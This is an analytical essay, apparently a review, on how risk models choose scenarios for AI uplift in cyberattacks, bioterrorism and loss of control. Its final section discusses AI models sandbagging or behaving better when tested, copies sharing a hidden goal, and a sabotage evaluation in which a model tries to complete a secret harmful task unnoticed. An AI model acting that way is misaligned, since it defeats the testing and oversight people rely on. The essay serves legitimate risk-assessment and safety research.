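The paper split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, from early research on the victim to the final damage. Each scenario has one main path with at most 14 steps. Attackers can sometimes complete a step by alternative techniques, but they cannot take a different path. In scenarios 5 and 6, for example, they always get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, though real ransomware gangs have other ways in. The paper considered drawing a tree of every route through one typical company's network, but rejected this because a single network would not reflect the variety of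 real ones, there is little data on particular networks, and experts might have found the number of branches impossible to estimate.

The model includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but makes it hard to account for help that improves an attack without being essential to it. For example, better research on a victim makes a deceptive email more convincing, but an attacker who does the research badly can still send the email. In some scenarios, the team sets the research step to 100% and relies on experts to raise the probability of a later step to reflect AI's help. If an expert forgets to do this, the estimate omits that help. The model also treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it cannot represent an attacker who gets in but leaves traces that make the next step harder.

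The definitions of the victims are narrow too. A small company in scenario 5 has 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. A large one in scenario 6 has revenue of $250 million to $1 billion. Companies with revenue between $50 million and $250 million fall outside both models, as do those above $1 billion. The largest corporations differ from the others in how hard they are to attack and how much they can lose, which are the things the models estimate, so the companies in either band can't easily stand in for them.

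The team counts harm only in US dollars, so that all nine scenarios share a unit. It acknowledges that cyberattacks can also do psychological, reputational and physical harm, and that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. The simplification matters little for invoice fraud, but for sabotage it may leave out the harm people fear most. A dollar figure is also a poor measure of what a country loses when another state steals its weapons designs.

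Scenario 3 shows how hard it is to divide cybercrime into separate scenarios. An access broker steals passwords and sells them, and by then the victim has lost little beyond the cost of cleaning up its computers. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords. Buyers can use them in several ways, but the team modeled only one, a ransomware attack, and estimated that stage much more roughly than the broker's own work. This certainly leaves out some harm. But modeling every use could count the same theft twice, because the criminals in scenario 2 also start with bought passwords. The team suggests linking the models in future, so that the output of one becomes the input of another.

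### What the nine models showed

For every scenario, the team estimated the expected yearly loss at the baseline and at two levels of AI ability. At the lower level, attackers have unrestricted access to AI as good as the best of October 2025. At the higher level, they have a hypothetical system that can reliably do every task in two cyber benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The best results the team used for October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

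The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk rose most in the phishing scenario, where the estimators reasoned that existing systems were already good at writing personalised emails and gathering information about their recipients. The size of the uplift was not clearly linked to the attacker's level. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the harm per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver.

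The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and large-company ransomware. Taken literally, this would mean that AI makes attackers worse at their work. Part of the explanation is that the estimates for all but one scenario, which had a human panel, came from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating five different security specialists. According to its written reasoning, current AI tools would cause friction and mislead skilled attackers. This is possible, but according to the same reasoning, a top-level attacker could probably limit the friction.

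A second cause was statistical. For each quantity, such as the number of attackers, the team uses a distribution with this average:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{low} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{high}}{6}$$

The team found that its simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which pulled the averages down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 150, giving an average of 40. A simulated expert then considers the same attackers with AI, agrees that 20 is the most likely number, and gives a range of 15 to 25. The average falls to 20, which halves the estimated risk although the expert never claimed that there would be fewer attackers.

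These two results also cast doubt on the screening. Both scenarios had passed the rule that AI should be likely to help, so either the team was wrong to expect uplift or the estimates are wrong. The team's explanation suggests the problem lies in the estimates. If so, they cannot show whether the rule worked or whether it wrongly removed other scenarios.

The human panel assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability and explained the reasons for all 50 sets of figures. SaferAI gave the same scenario to its simulated experts for comparison. The two groups' probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

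Gaps of that size compound when the model multiplies the factors. If the simulated estimate is 70% below the human one for both the number of attackers and the harm per attack, the product is only 9% of the human figure. The human experts' uplift in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated uplift. The human figures are not fully reliable either. For the number of attackers or a similar quantity, one expert gave a value a third as large as the baseline, apparently by overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability for one factor.

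 The team itself warns that all of its experts might be far from the truth.

The gap matters when comparing scenarios. If the simulated experts' estimates were too low by the same proportion in every scenario, the ranking of the nine would not change, but nothing suggests that they were. The estimates therefore cannot show which scenario deserves the most attention, let alone whether a rejected one would have ranked higher. One human reviewer checked the simulated uplift figures for implausible values, which is a weak safeguard for eight models.

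The paired scenarios gave mixed results on whether better AI shifts attackers toward bigger targets. In the ransomware models, the number of gangs attacking small companies rose as AI improved, but the number attacking large ones changed little. In the infrastructure models, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, while successful attacks on large facilities rose less. The team concludes that the question needs more direct modelling.

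### How much of the risk the nine represent

SaferAI said it aimed to cover "a good proportion of common and impactful attack types". Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker would want to know how a new AI system would affect total cyber risk, which the nine models do not show. The researchers had often narrowed a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, and covering more of the field with the same accuracy would take many more models.

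The two statements differ widely but are compatible, because an attack type can be common and damaging while the modelled version of it, with one way in and one size of victim, accounts for a small part of the losses. Neither paper estimates what share of the risk the nine cover. Murray and colleagues write that models used to decide whether to release an AI system must represent a sufficiently large part of the risk. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether these nine meet that condition.

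The models are better suited to questions within a single scenario than to comparisons with a risk tolerance, which depend on how many other kinds of attack exist. For example, a security team can use them to examine at which steps AI would help a ransomware gang most and where extra defences would do the most good.

### Attacks with no past

The method has particular trouble with attacks that do not happen today. SaferAI expresses uplift as the risk with AI divided by the baseline risk. If no hobbyist currently attacks a certain kind of industrial plant, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. Subtracting the baseline still works in principle, but the experts then have to estimate the number of future attackers with no existing figures to start from. In the other scenarios, they start from crime figures and past cases and judge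 how much AI would change those numbers.

An attack method that nobody has imagined is even harder to model, because there is no scenario to put to the experts. With the hobbyist and the plant, analysts at least know which question they cannot answer. Murray and colleagues say that an entirely new kind of attack would need a different approach to modelling.

The two SaferAI papers give different weight to novel attacks. The methods paper's list of things to look for when choosing scenarios includes unprecedented attacks that AI might make possible, such as attacks on electrical grids or banks at a scale that overwhelms their defences. None of the cyber paper's four rules calls for such attacks, and all nine of its scenarios come with historical examples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favoured familiar attacks over novel combinations that experts had suggested, such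 as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They argue that such combinations would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

That was a reasonable bet for a one-year forecast ending in December 2026, but a developer choosing safeguards for a system that will be in use for longer needs to look further ahead. One part of the bet already looks weaker, since the attackers in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were AI agents.

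### Starting from recorded attempts

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Google's security company Mandiant. It sorts them into seven archetypes: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. SaferAI later adapted this list.

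They then divided attacks into stages using the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard sequence developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, and asked experts how much each step costs an attacker. In Murray and colleagues' summary of the method, a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total resources. The final part of the method is to measure how much AI reduces the cost of the bottlenecks. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and one step accounts for $40,000 of that. An AI system that halves the cost of this step makes the attack 20% cheaper. Halving the cost of a $2,000 step saves only 1%, so an evaluator can reasonably ignore that step.

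This approach covers more types of attack than a list of nine detailed cases, because analysts select mostly among steps. It also works better when the baseline is zero, since experts can estimate the cost of an attack that nobody has carried out. But to estimate harm from a fall in cost, an analyst would have to judge how many more people would attack and how much damage they would do. SaferAI prefers probabilities because using cost requires analysts to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit, though it concedes that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

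The 12,000 attempts are a much firmer basis than a workshop's guesses, but they would leave out attackers who hid their use of AI well and uses that became possible only with later systems. SaferAI's list inherits some of this bias through the categories it borrowed, so agreement between the two lists is weak evidence that either is complete.

### Starting from the worst outcomes

The Frontier Model Forum describes a third route, which typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure or great economic damage from data breaches. Companies can identify these outcomes by studying past catastrophes, consulting or surveying experts, and holding workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. They then write a detailed scenario for each outcome, specifying the type of attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the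 estimated damage. Finally, they look for the stages where attackers currently struggle and AI could help them. The Forum also advises companies to update their scenarios regularly as attackers change their behaviour.

Choosing scenarios by severity keeps rare disasters that choosing by prevalence would remove, but companies only partly do this. The Forum notes that their thresholds concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm. One reason it gives is that skilled attackers may gain less from AI, which puts uplift ahead of severity. SaferAI's list covers skilled attackers better, with three of its nine scenarios at OC4 or OC5.

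GovAI's worm report, by Halstead and Righetti, is an example of a published risk model that uses a severity-first choice of scenario. It studies a single scenario in depth, in which AI helps attackers build worms that destroy or lock data on a very large number of computers. Halstead and Righetti give three main reasons for this choice.

The first is past damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017, cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion by their estimate, and modestly altered versions could plausibly have cost about $100 billion. One attack like NotPetya every ten years would average $1 billion a year in damage, but a list based on prevalence could miss it because almost any single year would contain no such attack.

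Many people would also be willing to release such a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, when computer security was much weaker, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security has since improved enough that most individual hackers can no longer do this, and states have carried out the major recent attacks.

Their remaining reason is that one narrow skill seems to hold attackers back, the ability to develop what the report calls "elite exploits". These are tools that can break into widely used software without the victim doing anything. A leak in April 2017 was close to an experiment on this. A group released exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much broader set of skills.

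A scenario with a single bottleneck is convenient for AI developers, who can test for one ability and tie safeguards to the result, but it is not necessarily more dangerous. An attack that needs ten skills ranks lower because it is harder to link to a test, even if AI is improving all ten. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar effect on the choice of domains.

The report handles the zero-baseline problem better than SaferAI's method does. It splits the risk into how capable attackers are, how willing they are and how much damage they could do. Low-skilled hackers launch almost no major worms today, so their current rate is a poor guide to what they would do with AI. Their behaviour before 2005 gives some evidence of their willingness, and the size of the group gives a starting point for the number of attackers. The approach works because major worms were once easier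 to launch, so it would be much less useful for an attack that no amateur has ever been able to carry out.

To estimate the uplift, between July 2025 and January 2026 Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. They compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

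The resulting risk model implied that expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without going through the model's steps, and their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The direct estimate is a useful check because respondents can account for routes to a worm attack that the model omits. SaferAI's cyber paper does not include an equivalent check.

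These figures are conditional on AI reaching that level, so they do not forecast what worms will cost in 2026. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat them as a guide to the order of magnitude. The respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The survey also took place before AI's ability to develop exploits improved dramatically with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031 and the median forecaster expected 2029, but the report now describes both dates as conservative.

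Studying one scenario in depth leaves out the others. Halstead and Righetti explicitly exclude other kinds of worm, espionage, attacks that cause physical damage, and harm to health or international relations. They also exclude worms that use AI to rewrite themselves after release, arguably the kind that depends most on AI. Searching for the worst outcomes still tends to favor past events, because people find it easiest to picture disasters that have already happened. The Forum's examples of catastrophic attacks are NotPetya and the 1988 Morris Worm.

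## How biological attack scenarios are chosen

SaferAI could build its list of cyberattacks from crimes that happen every day, but terrorists have rarely tried to use disease as a weapon, and none has ever started an epidemic. Analysts therefore can't choose biological scenarios by how common they are, so they reason about who might attack and what AI would change for them. Luca Righetti of GovAI, who later co-wrote the worm report, has published one of the few models that use this reasoning to produce a numerical estimate.

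### Attacker, agent, stage and death toll

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts biological threats by four attributes and then models a small subset of the resulting categories.

| Attribute | Options | What the scenario keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Non-expert individuals, highly skilled individuals, and three sizes of group up to a state-backed programme | One to five people acting on their own |
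| Agent | Epidemic pathogens, weaponised bacteria, lesser germs and toxins, agents against crops, entirely novel organisms | Pathogens that can cause an epidemic |
| Source of the agent | Making it, getting it from a supplier, collecting it in nature, stealing it | Making it |
| Route to harm | Deliberate release, accident, threat, other uses | Deliberate release |

The options give 400 possible combinations, and the scenario covers two, one for each kind of individual. Righetti chose epidemics partly because they are among the few threats that could kill more than 100,000 people. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. SaferAI's rule of historical prevalence would have excluded this scenario, and its realism rule probably would have too, since an amateur making a virus is about as unrealistic today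 as an amateur shutting down a power company.

The modeller also has to decide which parts of an attack AI would help with. Righetti names three barriers that stop most people, which are finding a pathogen that would spread, doing the laboratory work, and carrying out the plan without getting caught. The experts he interviewed mostly said that no single barrier stops everyone. He therefore defines an AI capability for each barrier and combines these capabilities in stages.

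The last choice is the minimum death toll. An outbreak counts in this model if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The threshold is 100,000 deaths in the surveys discussed below and 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, would not meet any of these thresholds. A high threshold limits the analysis to catastrophes, but it excludes the only kind of biological attack that has happened.

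The scenario leaves out state weapons programmes, terrorist organisations and well-funded groups working with anthrax. It also leaves out Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on the weapons. Righetti writes that other scenarios need their own analysis and his estimate is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

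Qualitative analyses narrow the range of scenarios in similar ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as intentional, caused by humans, and linear, meaning that one step leads directly to the next. Laboratory accidents and AI systems acting on their own do not fit this description.

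### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Righetti's model multiplies six factors:

*deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

Righetti imagines a randomised trial which finds that access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11% within three months. Righetti also assumes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table shows the assumptions before and after access to AI. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

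| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

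(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of attack of about 0.8% without AI and 5.7% with it. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, so AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1% (0.15% to 1.05% in his simulations). At about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, he reports a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range for the higher figure of 1,200 to 305,000. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion. These figures assume no added safeguards, and estimates also vary with how much risk reduction is attributed to safeguards.

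Righetti calls these figures expected deaths, which normally means averages, but they are the medians of his simulations. The averages are higher because a few enormous epidemics raise them. Multiplying his published probabilities by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 and 26,000.

The measured gain accounts for just part of the sevenfold rise. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the chance of an epidemic rises about threefold, to a little under 0.5%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the PhDs' success rate, raise everyone else's tenfold, and lead twice as many non-PhDs to try once they knew it could help. These are sensible guesses, but the trial would not have measured any of them.

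AI's help with planning changes nothing in the table because Righetti treats two effects as cancelling out. He expects AI to make operations easier, but he also expects the people who get through the laboratory stage with its help to be less exceptional than those who manage it unaided.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The summary on GovAI's website, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, so readers may find two sets of results under the same title.

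### Two cases in thirty years

The shortage of past attacks most weakens the estimate of how many people would try. Righetti found a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had science degrees. A review by Rose Hadshar found about two graduates who might plausibly have switched to an epidemic pathogen if they had been able to. Righetti used two cases in thirty years as one of his starting points.

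Two attempts are too few for a precise estimate. If attempts occur at random at a steady rate, a count of two is consistent with a true average of anywhere between about 0.4 and 6.3 per thirty years. The count may also be badly incomplete. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such attacks, which is over thirty times the official rate.

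He also estimated the rate from attempts to assassinate American presidents, which gave a figure ten times higher than the two cases did. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million people a year, and he suspected that some respondents had misread the question. He settled on 0.03, with a tenfold margin on either side. An error of that size in all three groups would change the final total by the same factor.

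Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. Thirty years without a deliberate epidemic rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 10% a year. Righetti's estimate with AI is 1.05% a year, about a tenth of that. If the true risk were 1.05%, thirty years would still pass without an epidemic 73% of the time, compared with 96% at his baseline of 0.15%, so a record of that length would hardly help distinguish the two rates.

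The few cases on record also differ from the scenario Righetti modelled. Aum Shinrikyo was an organised group. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, was a professional anthrax researcher. Al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. An analyst who followed precedent would therefore model a trained specialist or an organisation using a non-contagious agent. Righetti's choice makes sense if AI is about to change who can carry out which attacks, but it leaves him with no comparable past attackers to study. Halstead and Righetti did have comparable attackers to study when they applied a similar chain to computer worms, because individual hackers had once released worms regularly.

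### Asking about the outcome

Another response to the thin record is to ask experts to estimate the risk of an outcome without specifying how it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this in its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that language models had gained certain capabilities, and under different safeguards.

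*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year at the baseline and 1.5% a year if language models reach several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

This sort of question covers every attacker and every agent, so nobody has to list them. The institute also counted accidental releases in a later survey with a similar question. But respondents still have scenarios in mind and do not have to disclose them. An expert who thinks only of amateurs will give an estimate that covers only amateurs, and a reader cannot tell this from the answer. An outcome forecast is also little help to a developer who wants to know which step to block.

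Comparing the two approaches gives a rough idea of coverage, the share of a domain's risk that the modelled scenarios account for. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is half of the experts' 0.3%. His bar of 10,000 deaths is lower than theirs, but his range for deaths in an epidemic begins at 100,000, so most of his epidemics would count under either definition. With AI, his estimate is 1.05%, which is 70% of the experts' 1.5%, although the assumed capabilities differ. These ratios are only suggestive, and the two estimates are far from independent, because the same survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters also supplied evidence for several of Righetti's inputs.

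A TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh reports that most of the forecasters did not expect AI to outperform humans on the virology test until after 2030. AI had already done so, which means one of the conditions attached to the 1.5% estimate had already been met. The estimate depended on several capabilities together, so meeting one condition does not make 1.5% the right current figure. The forecasters' mistake does suggest that people can be sensible about what a capability would lead to and still be quite wrong about whether it exists.

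### Novices and experts in the developers' thresholds

AI developers choose the same kind of attacker when they write their capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous help with weapons. That threshold concerned significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", with undergraduate science degrees as the example, as quoted by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Righetti's model also centers on this kind of attacker.

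Anthropic now has two levels. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons and still focuses on people with basic training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. OpenAI's framework makes a similar distinction. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without human intervention.

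Both companies thus pair the unskilled attacker with a known weapon and reserve their upper level mainly for new weapons. Neither has a separate level for an expert who gets help with a known weapon. Yet on Righetti's inputs, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the present risk from lone attackers, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

One reason for the gap is that specialists need less help, so a test is less likely to detect that a system helped them. Another is that states can buy the skills they lack. Righetti cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on its biological weapons programme and the United States $700 million. A threshold for novices also catches many of the cases that matter for experts, because a system that can coach a novice would probably also help a specialist. But a system that speeds up a professional's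 research might still be of no use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Motive is another reason to focus on novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. People who want to kill indiscriminately and people who could make a virus are both rare, and the overlap between them is tiny. Anything that makes the skill common would enlarge that overlap.

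The distinction between novice and expert may also be getting less useful. Researchers have long had specialised AI tools for biology that only trained people could operate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their questions to AI agents, which will use a set of these tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that coordinate several tools across a complete workflow, including experiment planning and laboratory automation, and warns of new pathways to harm. In that scenario, the AI does much of the work that a novice would otherwise have to learn, so a trial of how well AI teaches people laboratory skills would be of little help in assessing it.

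### A trial with novices

The first good experimental evidence on the novice scenario came out in February 2026. The non-profit Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, had given 153 novices eight weeks, all the necessary materials and minimal instruction. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of the core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

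*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded, against 6.6% of the group without, or about four people against five. The difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better, which excludes Righetti's hypothetical gain of ten points. The comparison is loose because his threshold involves a full virus protocol, science graduates and three months, but the result is no evidence that the AI of mid-2025 had met that threshold.

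Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were known. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

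This reaction was reasonable. The trial showed that a typical novice got no measurable benefit in eight weeks from the models available that summer, and newer models have since appeared. The trial did not test experts, groups or AI agents that run tools themselves, and it involved no attack planning.

The trial lasted only eight weeks, so it also provides little evidence about unusually determined novices, who may be the ones to worry about. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of effort, 32% would still be trying after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. Based on the median survey answers, people who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' successes. On the other hand, the participants had a working laboratory and no need to hide, advantages an attacker would lack.

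*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued, shortly before the trial appeared, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The trial is evidence against this argument for ordinary novices, because most participants failed even with detailed help available. But an average over 153 volunteers cannot refute the Norwegian case, which is about what one exceptional person can do.

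### Whether the focus on novices lowers the total

Modelling only lone attackers lowers the estimate of total risk but raises the estimate of relative uplift, because Righetti chose the attackers whom AI could help most. In his model, AI raises the risk from lone attackers sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Other attackers account for the remaining half of the experts' 0.3% baseline. If AI gave them no help at all, which is an extreme assumption, the total would rise from 0.3% to 1.2%, or fourfold. For biological risk as a whole, the sevenfold figure would therefore exaggerate the relative change, and the 1.05% figure would understate the absolute risk.

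The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions fit this picture. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a new trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI, against 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success rate only a little more than doubled the risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%. Both estimates are consistent with novices accounting for about a third of the baseline risk, and the risk from them growing in proportion to their success rate. This rough calculation from medians suggests that most of today's risk comes from people other than novices, though some forecasters may have assumed that AI would help experts too.

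The choice of scenario matters most when a test of novices has a negative result, as it did in February. On Righetti's inputs, an AI that did nothing for novices but doubled the success rate of PhDs would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.28%, yet a company that tested only novices could conclude that its system adds nothing to biological risk. No published trial has measured whether current systems have this effect on PhDs.

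A risk model based on novice attackers can still overstate the total risk if its assumptions about novices are far too high. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates that freely downloadable models that significantly help amateurs would cause around 100,000 deaths a year, about eight times Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths. Greenblatt assumes a smaller rise in probability than Righetti does, somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year, but he has in mind pandemics like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. Righetti's typical epidemic kills 2.5 million. Their estimates for the same kind of attacker therefore differ mostly because of the size of the disaster. Greenblatt also says his estimate depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

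The toll also depends on whether the scenario includes only known viruses. When Righetti adds AI that helps discover new ones, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million and the yearly toll from 14,000 to 52,000. Nearly three-quarters of the deaths in his worst case therefore come from this capability, which companies place in their upper threshold, even though the attackers in the model are still lone individuals.

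## Why loss-of-control pathways are seldom given numbers

An analyst estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system has no population to count and no past catastrophe to study. Righetti had little evidence about bioterrorists, but he could count biology PhDs and study a couple of past cases. Murray and colleagues still expect SaferAI's method to work for loss of control, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. In 2026, when a critic argued that loss of control is a very different problem from nuclear safety, a member of the SaferAI team agreed and wrote that the organisation was taking a more qualitative approach to it.

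### Where the standard method breaks down

The cyber equation starts with the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system takes the attacker's place, and it is unclear how to count it. A developer may run many copies of one model. They share the same training, so if one has a dangerous goal, the others probably do too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets a million opportunities a year to do serious damage. If it misbehaves at random in one opportunity out of a million, the expected number of bad acts is one a year, and the developer can probably correct the fault after seeing it. Suppose instead that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that every copy shares a hidden goal and acts on it at every opportunity. Multiplying actors by attempts gives one expected bad act a year in both cases, but in the second,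 almost every year passes without any and the rare exception brings a million.

It is also unclear which event the probability should describe. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI system more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. The EU's Code of Practice leaves open the possibility that people regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. An estimate based on the Code's definition should be higher, because it also covers cases in which people regain control.

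The cyber experts began with crime figures and adjusted them for AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline, so the uplift is the whole risk and the experts have nothing to adjust. Developers often use the previous model as a substitute baseline. They reason that if it caused no disaster, a similar new model is probably safe too. This is reasonable for small improvements but much less so for large ones.

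Analysts also have no historical rate to use. The 2026 incidents with AI agents involved misbehaviour, but none was a catastrophe, and an analyst would have to guess how often such an incident would lead to one.

Loss-of-control scenarios are also hard to quantify because the inclination to do harm has to come from the system itself. Benchmarks measure what a system can do when asked, which works for misuse, where the attacker supplies the motive. But a high score on a hacking test is no evidence that a model would hack anyone unasked. Developers do test for inclination, by placing models in staged situations and reading their reasoning. Such tests can show that a model behaved well in the situations the testers thought of, but no established method converts that result into a yearly frequency.

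Test results may also be misleading, because a model might deliberately underperform or behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to cause underestimates in every risk model at once and to matter more than any other parameter. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the tests are accurate and 5% if they are not, with a 10% chance that they are not. The overall risk is then 0.59%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from the chance that the tests are wrong. Refining the 0.1% estimate would hardly change the total, and the 10% is a guess.

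### Arguing that the model is not capable enough

A developer can avoid most of these problems by showing that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Developers can show this with the tests they already have, without estimating whether the model would try.

Anthropic (2025) relied heavily on this argument in a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4. It defines sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions (ones that go against the developer's intentions) that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The report makes three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

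Part of the evidence for the claim about complex tasks is that Opus 4 still made occasional mistakes in two- or three-digit arithmetic and had tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. To test the claim about concealment, Anthropic gave the model a harmless task along with a secret harmful one and measured whether it could complete the harmful one unnoticed. Opus 4 did badly, and when it reasoned at length in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance in these tests.

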